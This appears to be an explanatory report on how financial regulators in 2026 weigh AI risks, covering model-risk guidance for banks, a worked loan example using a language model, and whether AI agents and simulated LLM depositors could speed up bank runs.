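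### Why these officials want countries to act together

Bailey made the argument in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. The FSB published the letter on 31 August 2026, as they met in Asheville, North Carolina. He wrote that the "risks associated with frontier AI", meaning the most capable models, "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Bailey thought AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and so damage confidence across the financial system, particularly because so many firms depend on so few technology suppliers.

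He asked governments to make the safe release and deployment of models a priority, and financial firms to make sure that they and their main suppliers can recover from an attack, according to the FSB's announcement (2026). Many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, as Seers reported for Reuters. This is probably his best argument for joint action. People anywhere can use a downloadable model, so strict rules on models in Britain do little to protect British banks if a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model without safeguards.

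Lagarde made a bolder comparison in Venice on 17 June, when she called for global governance of AI along the lines of the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for the promise of access to civilian nuclear technology.

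The nuclear comparison works best for building frontier models, which takes large data centers and many advanced chips. Inspectors could find those, much as they can find a uranium enrichment plant. The comparison works less well once a model is finished, because someone can copy its files in hours, while uranium is heavy, scarce and hard to hide. If open models follow the best closed ones within eight months, an agreement would have to cover many more developers than the few at the frontier.

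Europe would also want access to the technology, which is the other half of the nuclear bargain. Lagarde called the continent deeply vulnerable because it relies on AI from a handful of companies in one country, citing a 90-minute suspension of access to the most advanced models the weekend before, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*. Euro-area finance ministers had demanded access to Mythos, The Next Web reported. Tight limits on who may use such a model would keep it from criminals, but could also keep it from a Portuguese bank that wants to check its own software. Lagarde said that regulation could not stop AI and that Europe should prepare.

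The Next Web also reported that the ECB had tested 109 banks against an AI-powered cyberattack. This was probably the ECB's 2024 stress test, which also covered 109 banks and assessed how they would recover from an attack on the databases of their core systems. The test is relevant to Breeden's questions about recovery, but it took place well before Mythos and was not specifically about AI.

Georgieva was the least hopeful about new institutions. She pointed out that there is no world cybersecurity organization and said it was hard to imagine creating one in the current geopolitical climate. She asked for smaller measures, such as money for patching in national budgets and help for developing countries, whose weak defences attackers could use to reach everyone else.

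Michael Hsu, who until 2025 ran the US agency that supervises national banks, doubted that officials would act in time. At a Stanford forum in May he said, "We have to wait for the incident, which will happen," according to Stanford's *Experts explore AI's financial impact beyond the soundbites* (2026). Breeden wanted countries to cooperate before a crisis, but Hsu's prediction is closer to the history of the FSB, which countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis.

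### What exists and what is only a proposal

Countries already cooperate on cyber risk in finance, mostly through voluntary guidance. They have much less in place for the release of AI models.

| Measure | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| FSB common format for reporting cyber incidents | Published April 2025 | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules for how financial firms withstand and recover from disruption | In effect since January 2025 | Yes, in the EU |
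| FSB sound practices for adopting AI | Draft June 2026, final version due in October | No |
| Information-sharing on frontier models by the G7 cyber expert group | G7 leaders requested more in June 2026 | No |
| Comparable safety tests for AI models across countries | Proposal by Adrian and colleagues | – |
| Coordinated safeguards for releasing advanced models | Proposal by Bailey | – |
| Governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation | Proposal by Lagarde | – |

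The G7 leaders made their request at their Évian summit on 17 June. They also asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors, banks and technology companies. The text, which Breeden quoted in a footnote to her speech, commits governments to more talks but not to any particular rule.

The FSB can't impose rules either. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), its June draft, states that the FSB's decisions create no legal obligations, so members have to turn whatever they agree into domestic rules. The FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or write it to deal with frontier models, although some of the practices would help, according to Orrick. Two months later, Bailey told the G20 that frontier models were the most immediate concern.

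A stronger text would probably need American support. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation. GFMA, a trade association for global financial firms, addressed its comments on the draft to her (GFMA, 2026).

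## The case for flexible supervision under existing rules

Michelle Bowman has more influence than Barr over how Fed examiners treat AI. While Barr fears that banks will adopt AI with too few safeguards, Bowman fears that supervisors will make it so hard to use that some banks, especially small ones, go without it. She thinks existing law and banks' own risk management can handle much of the danger, and that supervisors should revise their guidance as the technology changes.

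She made this case on 27 April 2026 at a roundtable in Washington on cybersecurity and risk management. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators created by the Dodd-Frank Act and chaired by the Treasury secretary, hosted it as part of a series on AI for officials and people from the industry. The Fed published her remarks on 1 May.

### What Bowman wants to protect

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) called AI a "force multiplier" for finance and the wider economy. She said banks of all sizes already benefited from its efficiency and speed, but gave no figures.

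Another Fed governor, Lisa Cook, was more specific. Cook, who chairs the Board's committee on financial stability, discussed AI's benefits for finance before its risks in a speech at Stanford on 27 May, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026). She said that financial firms had started with laborious work such as compliance, call centers and back-office tasks, and that AI was helping them update old computer code. She thought it could also widen access to credit and free up money for lending, though these two benefits are forecasts, like most of Barr's warnings.

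Bowman's argument about small banks is mainly about fixed costs. If testing a language model and documenting its use cost $500,000 a year, a bank with $500 million in assets, which might earn $5 million, would spend a tenth of its profit on the work. A bank a thousand times larger would spend 0.01% of its profit. The real gap is smaller because the large bank would have more models to test, but a requirement that is minor for a big bank can still lead a small one to give up a useful tool. Bowman therefore wants small banks to have the flexibility to manage AI in ways that suit their structure and business.

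She cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how AI can make banks safer as well as less safe, since banks can use it to search their own software for flaws. Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were worried about getting access to it. If supervisors made banks wait a year before using a tool like this, attackers with a similar model would have a year's head start.

The pace of change also supports her case. The agencies' previous guidance on models lasted 15 years, from 2011 to 2026. If they had written detailed rules for chatbots in 2023, those rules would be of little use to a bank whose software now takes actions on its own. Even without AI-specific rules, banks must obey existing law. For example, a lender may not discriminate, whether a loan officer, a formula or a language model makes the decision.

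### What a bank does before it uses a model

Bowman's main example of a better approach was the new *model risk guidance*, which is supervisors' instructions to banks on testing, documenting and controlling the models they use. The Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April 2026. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

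The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition includes a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but not a simple sum in a spreadsheet.

A bank that follows the guidance starts by writing down what the default program is for. Its developers then choose the data and test the program, for example on loans it hasn't seen before. The bank then carries out *validation*, which checks whether the program performs as expected and where its limits are. The people who challenge the developers' work need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Validation generally comes before the bank first uses the program, but if the business need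 is urgent, the bank can start sooner, perhaps with a cap on how many loans the program handles.

The checks continue after that. If the program predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. The same principles apply to a program the bank buys, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

Much of this was already in the 2011 guidance. The main changes concern who should follow it and what happens if they don't.

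| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All that the agencies supervise | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Status | Supervisors' expectations | No criticism for departing from it |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

Management Solutions (2026), a consulting firm, notes that the 2011 text had no size threshold. The new guidance has one, but the agencies say it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complicated models.

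The third row may matter most in practice. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. So an examiner can't criticize a bank just for skipping validation, and has to show that doing so was unlawful or unsafe.

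The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Those models now come under the general guidance.

### What follows from leaving generative AI out

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance in a footnote, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management. Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning program that only produces a credit score, remain covered, as the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out.

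Bowman said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. It was probably a poor fit for language models for technical reasons. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but it has no similar figure for checking a language model's summary of a customer's complaint. Employees might also use a language model for hundreds of tasks, while a program that predicts defaults has only one. Because the supplier may also update the language model every few months, a bank that tried to validate every use in the traditional way might never finish.

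But removing an ill-fitting standard doesn't by itself give banks a better one. An article in the trade paper American Banker criticized the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially those of AI agents. It cited a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of later lawsuits would be a large percentage increase. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must still deal with the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

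The lack of a written standard could work against Bowman's aim. A cautious bank may keep AI out because it can't be sure of satisfying an examiner, while a bolder bank may go ahead with weak controls. Bowman herself complained that the agencies' guidance on outside suppliers had been too vague for too long. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future".

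### A loan decision with a language model

Both sides' arguments are easiest to test in lending. Suppose a 26-year-old electrician applies for a $15,000 loan to buy a van. She has never had a credit card or a mortgage, so she has a *thin file*, the lenders' term for a credit history too short to judge her by. A conventional lender might turn her down for that reason alone.

AI could help a loan applicant by drawing on additional evidence, such as rent payments. PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion* reports that Bowman said on 14 July that supervision should not hinder banks' use of AI, because it can bring more people into the financial system. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, added that she wanted to let banks decide how best to use new technology. The inclusion argument is probably the strongest part of her case. Caution harms people who would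 have repaid a loan but never got one, and they are hard to count.

In this example, the bank has a language model read the electrician's bank statements, rent records and a letter from her employer. The language model passes a few figures to an ordinary scoring program, which estimates how likely she is to default.

Her bank statements show deposits of $3,100, $4,300 and $3,700 over three months, an average of $3,700. But $1,200 of the second month's total was a transfer from her own savings. Without it, her average income is $3,300. She already pays $900 a month on other debts, and the van would add $420, so her debt payments would take 36% of her income on the first figure and 40% on the second. If the scoring program puts her chance of default at 7% in the first case and 9% in the second, and the bank lends only below 8%, she gets the loan only if the transfer is misread as income.

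**Repeatability.** If the bank runs her file 20 times, the language model might recognize the transfer 17 times and count it as pay the other three. Another applicant with identical finances could get a different answer by chance. The bank can deal with much of this by storing the figures from the first run, recording which version of the model produced them, and having the model mark the statement line each figure came from. An employee can then check the $1,200 in a few seconds.

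Cook described a similar approach in the Fed's experiments with AI agents. In the most promising designs, several agents conferred before reaching a conclusion, they had to consider opposing views, and researchers could check the result. For the electrician's loan, a second language model could check the first one's figures. This would catch some mistakes, though two models trained on similar text may well misread the same line in the same way.

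The bank can trace the refusal to the applicant's debt payments by changing that one figure in the scoring program and seeing how the score moves. It can then give her the specific reason it owes her. If the language model had made the decision, the bank would have to rely on the model's own explanation, which might be wrong.

The bank also has to know where its information came from. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the electrician's rights after a refusal depend on how the bank obtained her rent history. If a report from an outside company contributed to the refusal, the bank must tell her which company supplied it. A bank that puts all her documents into a language model together may lose track of their sources unless it records each one.

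International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) argues that applicants need a way to challenge a refusal because models using this sort of evidence can be wrong. The electrician can point out a mistake about her savings only if she knows the bank used her bank statements to work out her income.

PYMNTS's article on the refusals also reports a warning that rent and employment records can bias lending by acting as proxies, or facts that stand in for something the lender is not allowed to consider. A model that penalizes gaps in employment, for example, may give lower scores to women who took time off to have children, even though it has no data on applicants' sex.

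A bank can pass a sensible bias test and still treat people unfairly. For example, it could change the names on 1,000 applications from women's to men's and see whether the scores move. They might not, even if employment gaps act as a proxy for sex, because the gaps would still be there. To find the proxy, the bank would have to check whether, among past borrowers who repaid equally well, women had received lower scores.

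The new guidance covers the scoring program but not the language model that feeds it. Whoever validates the scoring program still has a reason to ask where the $3,700 came from, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. But if the bank dropped the scoring program and let the language model decide alone, the guidance wouldn't cover any of the process, even though the decisions would be harder to explain and repeat.

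### New instructions for examiners

Regulators have since filled part of this gap with documents for their own staff. On 16 September 2026, the umbrella group for state banking regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to review a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could apply to many of the small banks that the April guidance mostly leaves out.

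The OCC followed on 4 November, twelve days before Barr spoke in Milan, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners evaluating how banks use AI in their normal business. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the framework covers lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and trading, among other uses, and that the OCC prepared it with the help of AI.

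Much of the OCC's framework is what Bowman had been asking for. Under the framework, examiners should fit their work to the size of the bank and the importance of its use of AI, and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. It also sets no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

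The framework lets a bank rate the risk of an AI tool by what could go wrong, how much of the decision the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the tool, instead of by how advanced the technology is. In the loan example, a language model that refuses loans on its own would rank above one that only reads bank statements. A very capable model that drafts internal memos could rank below both. This approach is sensible and should stay useful longer than a list of technologies. But the framework is only a resource for examiners, and a bank that rates its tools badly has not broken a rule by doing so.

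### Where Barr and Bowman part

Barr agrees with much of this. In February 2025, while he still ran supervision, he urged regulators to be agile and flexible about AI. At the Singapore festival that November, he said he was "very bullish" about AI's effect on productivity (Lee, 2025, *US Fed governor cautions on easing safeguards*). He worried that the United States would go too far in lowering guardrails, in a way that "opens us up to too much risk", as Bloomberg Law quoted him. He wanted regulators to balance innovation against stability, which Bowman says she wants too.

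Bowman also wants limits on how banks use AI. She began the work on the Financial Stability Board's draft of sound practices for AI. In her July *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) asked for comments on where the draft was too prescriptive and where it missed important risks. She said low-risk uses should get a lighter touch and safeguards mattered most for high-risk ones. Cook wanted experiments to come with "strong governance and risk management".

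Bowman and Barr disagree about when a supervisor should step in. Bowman has been shifting the focus of the Fed's examiners toward material financial risks, with priority given to problems that could make a bank fail. Barr wants clear guardrails in place as AI enters core financial work, before anything has gone badly wrong.

Suppose an examiner finds that the tool at the electrician's bank misreads three files in 20, but the bank has made only a few hundred loans with it and lost almost nothing. An examiner following Bowman's approach would probably mention the problem and spend the day on something that could cause the bank to fail. The examiner would be more likely under Barr's approach to insist on a fix before the bank used the tool for all its lending.

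Bowman's approach works best when a bank bears the losses from its own mistakes. A bank that lends to people who can't repay loses money, so it has a strong reason to fix the error without anyone telling it to. It has less reason to worry about wrongly refusing good applicants, since it may never learn that they would have repaid, and almost no reason to worry that 40 other banks use the same model. Under the April guidance, a bank should consider how several of its own models could fail together because they share data or assumptions, but Barr's warnings about AI and financial stability are mostly about what happens between banks.

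Flexible supervision also requires enough skilled examiners. Checking whether a bank followed a fixed rule can be fairly quick, but judging whether its controls suit its particular use of AI takes more time and skill. On 18 November 2025, a week after his Singapore speech, Barr spoke out against weakening bank supervision and cutting its staff. If supervisors rely more on examiners' judgment while employing fewer examiners, some banks' AI tools will get little scrutiny.

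Neither side has much direct evidence. Bowman said in July that the Fed had seen a noticeable increase in AI use at banks of all sizes. The 2011 guidance was in force until April, so much of that growth probably happened under the rules she thought supervisors had stretched too far. The rules didn't stop banks from adopting AI, although banks might have adopted it faster without them. Barr has not pointed to a bank that lost money or mistreated customers because the agencies loosened their guidance, but seven months was a short time for such a case to come to light.

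## Could AI agents cause a bank run in minutes?

An AI agent could send one customer's savings to another bank in seconds, but a bank run requires a large share of depositors to move their money at once. Barr warned that agents could cause a run in minutes. Whether they could depends mainly on how much money they can move and how quickly the threatened bank can raise cash.

### Why depositors run

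In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of how a run can ruin a bank even if its loans are good. The example below is a simple version.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 at a bank. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends $8,000 for a year at 10% interest. It promises $100 to anyone who withdraws early and $110 to anyone who waits until the end of the year. If it has to sell loans early, it gets 75 cents for each dollar it lent.

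In a normal year, 20 people need their money early, and the cash covers them. The loans then bring in $8,800, exactly enough to pay the other 80 people $110 each. But if all 100 people try to withdraw at once, the bank can raise only $8,000: $2,000 in cash and $6,000 from selling every loan. The first 80 people in the queue get their $100 and the last 20 get nothing.

| Your choice | Only the 20 who need cash withdraw | Everyone else withdraws |
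|---|---|---|
| Wait | $110 | $0 |
| Withdraw | $100 | 80% chance of $100 |

A depositor does better by doing what she expects the other depositors to do, so she may run even if she knows the bank's loans are good. Depositors can therefore bring about a run by expecting one, and they can also avoid one by expecting each other to wait.

With these numbers, waiting becomes the worse choice once 38 of the 100 people withdraw. By then the bank has sold so many loans at a loss that the people who wait will get less than $100 each.

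A bank that must sell loans within minutes will probably get a worse price than one with a week to find buyers. If the price drops from 75 cents on the dollar to 50, waiting becomes the worse choice after 27 withdrawals instead of 38. So faster withdrawals could make a run more likely as well as shorter.

Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can prevent this kind of run. If the government guarantees deposits, a customer who waits will be paid whatever the others do, so she has no reason to hurry. GARP (2024), a professional body for risk managers, says runs that start with panic are now far less common, largely because of insurance. In the United States, insurance generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Depositors with money above that limit, called *uninsured deposits*, still have a reason to run.

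### How agents could start one

Barr argues that AI agents could remove the need for customers to make each transfer themselves. For example, a customer might tell her agent to keep her savings somewhere safe. If her bank then announced a $2 billion loss on its bonds, the agent could read the news, see the bank's share price falling and move her money to her account at another bank in less than a minute, without her having to do anything.

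Thousands of other agents read the same news. Some have instructions to ignore bond losses but move deposits out if the bank's share price drops by 20%, which it does at 9:04. Others are only looking for a better savings rate and happen to find one that morning. The bank's treasurer, who manages its cash, notices the outflow at 9:06 and starts phoning people who might buy the bank's bonds or lend against them. Barr fears that the cash would be gone before the treasurer finished the calls or supervisors met to discuss the outflow.

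The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already described AI tools that could instantly move deposits between banks according to criteria set by the customer, such as the interest rate or how safe each bank seemed. Rules requiring banks to identify their customers might not stop such a tool from opening new accounts once the customer had given it her documents and permission. The IMF also thought loyalty to a bank might count for less as banking became more digital, and that runs could become much more frequent. Barr put more weight on the speed of each run.

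### Silicon Valley Bank

The best real example for judging Barr's warning is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology companies that failed on 10 March 2023. Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, led the review of the failure that the Federal Reserve (2023) published seven weeks later.

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review. The average for other large banks, excluding the very largest, was 41%.

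On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress, and on Thursday they withdrew over $40 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Weinstein (2023), in *$42 billion in one day*, gives the more exact figure of $42 billion, taken from a regulatory filing. Between Thursday evening and Friday morning, SVB told supervisors that it expected depositors to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

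Actual and expected withdrawals came to about 85% of SVB's deposits. In the 2008 crisis, Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days, according to estimates the Federal Reserve cites. SVB's outflow on that Thursday was more than 30 times the daily average at either bank.

People managed this without AI agents. They used phone calls and banking apps, and entrepreneurs urged one another to withdraw on private message boards and Slack channels, according to PBS's *Bank runs used to be slow*. Barr wrote at the time that social media, a closely connected group of depositors and technology "may have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs", as quoted in American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?*

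Some bankers think SVB was a special case. Randell Leach, who ran another Californian bank, argued in FM magazine's *Social media-driven bank runs burden regulators with a bigger problem* that SVB's customers mingled in the same circles to a degree that is rare elsewhere. New York Community Bank's experience supports this view. It had $116 billion in assets when it got into trouble in early 2024, and its customers had the same apps and social media as SVB's. But GARP noted that by mid-March it had suffered nothing like SVB's collapse.

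Technology let SVB's customers withdraw their money quickly, but they also had a strong reason to do it, since nearly all their money was uninsured and the bank had lost a lot on its bonds. They also heard the same warning from people they trusted. AI agents matter most if they could give the same warning to customers who have never met. A million strangers whose agents use the same model and read the same news might react as similarly as a few thousand founders in the same chat groups.

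### A run in under seven minutes

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $20 billion of *liquid assets*, meaning cash and securities that it can quickly turn into cash without a large loss. If customers withdraw 2% of the deposits, or $2 billion, every hour, which is close to SVB's pace on its worst day, the liquid assets last ten hours, and the treasurer has a working day to find more cash.

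If agents can move 30% of the deposits and do so evenly over ten minutes, the bank loses $3 billion a minute and runs out of liquid assets after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. But if two thirds of the agents' money is insured and stays, only $10 billion leaves, and the bank still has $10 billion of liquid assets after ten minutes.

| Assumption | Money that leaves | Liquid assets |
|---|---|---|
| Agents move 30% of all deposits | $30bn | Gone in 6 min 40 s |
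| Same, but two thirds of that money is insured and stays | $10bn | $10bn left |
| Same, but only 41% is uninsured and leaves, the average for large banks | $12.3bn | $7.7bn left |
| Same, but 94% is uninsured and leaves, the share at SVB | $28.2bn | Gone in about 7 min |
| Agents move only 10% of all deposits | $10bn | $10bn left |

The amount of money that leaves matters more than the speed. The bank has liquid assets worth 20% of its deposits, so it runs out only if customers withdraw more than that. If two thirds of the money that agents control stays in the bank, agents would have to control over 60% of all deposits to use up the liquid assets. The speed determines whether the bank can raise more cash before the first $20 billion is gone.

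The example also assumes that agents withdraw all the uninsured money and none of the insured money. Agents with different instructions would probably withdraw at different times, and some wouldn't withdraw at all. But an agent that simply follows an order to withdraw at the first bad news would take insured money too, as would one seeking a higher interest rate.

Agents might also make runs less likely. A frightened customer may not remember how much of her money the government insures, but an agent can quickly check and leave the insured money where it is. It could also split $1 million among four banks so that insurance covers all of it. If many customers had their agents do this, banks would have fewer uninsured deposits and fewer customers with a reason to run.

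### Why sceptics think it is unlikely

Technical hurdles and depositor inertia made it unlikely that Meta's agent Muse, or any other, would move everyone's deposits out of their banks any time soon, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). The trade paper American Banker published the article on 1 October 2026, more than six weeks before Barr's speech.

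An agent faces several technical hurdles in moving a customer's money. It has to log in, get past security codes that the bank sends to the customer's phone, and have another account ready to receive the money. Two industry leaders point out in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) that banks designed their fraud and identity controls for human customers. Those controls may well stop agents acting for real customers along with thieves. Many US transfers between banks also go through in batches and may not arrive until the next working day, although instant payment systems operate around the clock.

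Many banks also limit how much a customer can send in a day. Suppose the $30 billion in the example belongs to a million households with $30,000 each, and the bank lets each household send $5,000 a day online. Even if every agent tries to withdraw everything at once, only $5 billion can leave on the first day, and the $20 billion of liquid assets lasts four days instead of under seven minutes. The government also insures all of this money, so most of the households have no good reason to run.

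These protections are weaker for companies. A company may need to send $5 million on payday, so its limits are much higher, and most of a balance that large is uninsured. An essay published by Fintech Takes suggests that businesses might also let AI software pay invoices and manage their cash, with people stepping in only when necessary. A person who sees a warning may pause or call the bank, while a corporate treasury program may simply carry out its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*. The article says fraud could trigger a run, for example if a wave of hacked accounts or false balances made customers think their money wasn't safe. A very fast run is therefore most plausible at a bank that, like SVB, has a few thousand business customers with large balances.

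The argument from inertia holds for now but may not for long. Many people leave their savings in accounts that pay almost nothing because moving the money is tedious. Once a customer has set up an agent to move it for her, her inertia no longer keeps the money in place, and it may even keep the agent running long after she has forgotten her instructions. Inertia therefore slows the adoption of agents but does little to restrain those already in use. In *The end of inertia*, the consulting firm McKinsey expects agents to threaten banks' revenue for this reason.

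Agents already face fewer hurdles outside banks. Charles reports that they have made over 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. x402 uses *stablecoins*, digital tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for dollars. *AgentBank* (2026), a proposed design for a bank whose depositors are AI agents, says that agents use such systems to buy things like data and access to other software. Many of these purchases are probably tiny, and the transaction count doesn't measure how much money moved.

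*AgentBank* also treats runs as a greater danger when the depositors are automated. In its design, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, paying everyone in full on a first-come, first-served basis leaves the losses to those who ask last, and software can ask very quickly.

### Warnings in Congress

Some of the strongest claims about agents and bank runs came from Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bill Foster, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that deals with banks, at hearings of the US House of Representatives.

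Johnson testified in December 2025, at a hearing on how much capital banks should have. He said that once AI spotted a weakness, "it'll be seconds, not minutes, before the deposits run out the door", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary. He admitted that the exact effects were uncertain, but said that many people would rely on a few large models and common algorithms, so their agents could all make the same decision. He and senior members wanted regulators to study this before letting large banks operate with less capital.

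Foster told the same hearing that runs could happen at the speed of AI instead of the speed of internet gossip. On 26 March 2026, he described everyone's personal agent saying "get my money out" within minutes, according to Nimitz Tech (2026). On 4 June, he told the heads of the Fed and three other regulators that they were not prepared for such a run. He thought the run on SVB could have taken seconds instead of hours with AI agents, Banking Dive reported. In an interview five days later, he imagined everyone giving their agent a standing order to take the money out "if you even hear a rumor that my bank is in trouble".

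Johnson and Foster both went further than Barr, who spoke of minutes. An agent can decide to leave within seconds, but the customer's money leaves only when the bank processes the payment. Neither man said how much money agents could already move, so their testimony supports preparing for the danger more than it shows that the danger is close. Foster's standing order is also fairly extreme. It would move a customer's money every time someone posted a false rumor, and she might soon change it.

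### What simulated depositors do

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave as depositors. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor saw the bank's finances from the previous round and its own balance, then gave a probability that it would withdraw. The program used that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. The bank paid withdrawals from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and it could survive if enough depositors stayed.

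The bank failed in 27 of 35 games (77%), although nobody had told the models to cause trouble. Two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM each lost all five of their games, while DeepSeek's model saved the bank every time. But DeepSeek's model failed all five times in a similar game in which lenders decided whether to renew a loan.

Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members promised to leave their money in place, and the program enforced the promise. Failures fell to 26% of games. When the bank instead paid depositors to stay, it still failed in 46% of games, partly because the promised payments added to what it owed. A large number of early promises to stay seemed to help most, because they gave the other depositors a reason to expect the bank to survive.

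Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was likely without coordination, and they say their results are not forecasts, so the 77% doesn't estimate how often real banks would fail. The game had no deposit insurer or central bank, and it measured time in rounds, so it can't show whether a run would take minutes or days. But it supports Johnson's point about relying on a few models. If most of a bank's customers used DeepSeek's model, the bank might be safer than if they used GLM, and bank supervisors wouldn't normally know which model they used.

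Another simulation, in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), comes closer to real banking by limiting how many withdrawals the bank can process at a time. It also gives the AI-simulated depositors a social network based on Twitter activity in March 2023, so that some react mainly to the bank's finances and others mainly to what people around them are saying. Such models could eventually help test whether faster agents or slower payment systems matter more.

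### Losing cheap deposits slowly

Agents that move deposits to earn more interest could hurt banks without causing a run. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move households' cash from accounts paying the US average of 0.1% to accounts paying 3% to 5%, according to *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, an item on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This would probably happen over months or years and is a different problem from a bank run, although he called it one.

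Suppose the bank in the example has $40 billion in accounts that pay 0.1%, which costs it $40 million a year. If agents start moving this money, the bank can keep it by paying 4%, at a cost of $1.6 billion a year. A bank of this size might earn a little over $1 billion a year, so it would have to charge more for loans, cut other costs or shrink. Its customers would be better off, at least as savers. A household with $20,000 would earn $800 a year instead of $20.

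The bank has time to respond to this. An emergency loan from the Fed wouldn't help much because the problem is the bank's profits. The money also usually ends up at another bank, which can lend it out. A run is more dangerous because a profitable bank can still run out of cash in one morning.

A slow loss of deposits can still lead to a run. SVB's deposits began to shrink in 2022, as its customers spent their cash and raised less from investors. The bank sold bonds in March 2023, and when it announced the loss on them, depositors rushed to withdraw their money. If agents gradually moved low-interest deposits out of a bank and it sold bonds at a loss to cover the withdrawals, the same agents might read its announcement of the loss and withdraw the remaining deposits.

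### What could stop a fast run

The main defence is cash the bank can borrow quickly. The Fed lends to banks through its *discount window*, taking loans or bonds as collateral. A bank that has pledged collateral in advance doesn't need to find a buyer for its assets. In the example, if the bank could borrow $15 billion this way, it would have $35 billion in all, enough to cover the whole $30 billion if agents moved it. But the loan would have to arrive within 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

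SVB hadn't tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022 and didn't have enough collateral in place. It had also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis. The Fed's review concluded that better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably not have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about SVB's weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They already had months to get those weaknesses fixed, and faster emergency lending wouldn't have given them a better chance.

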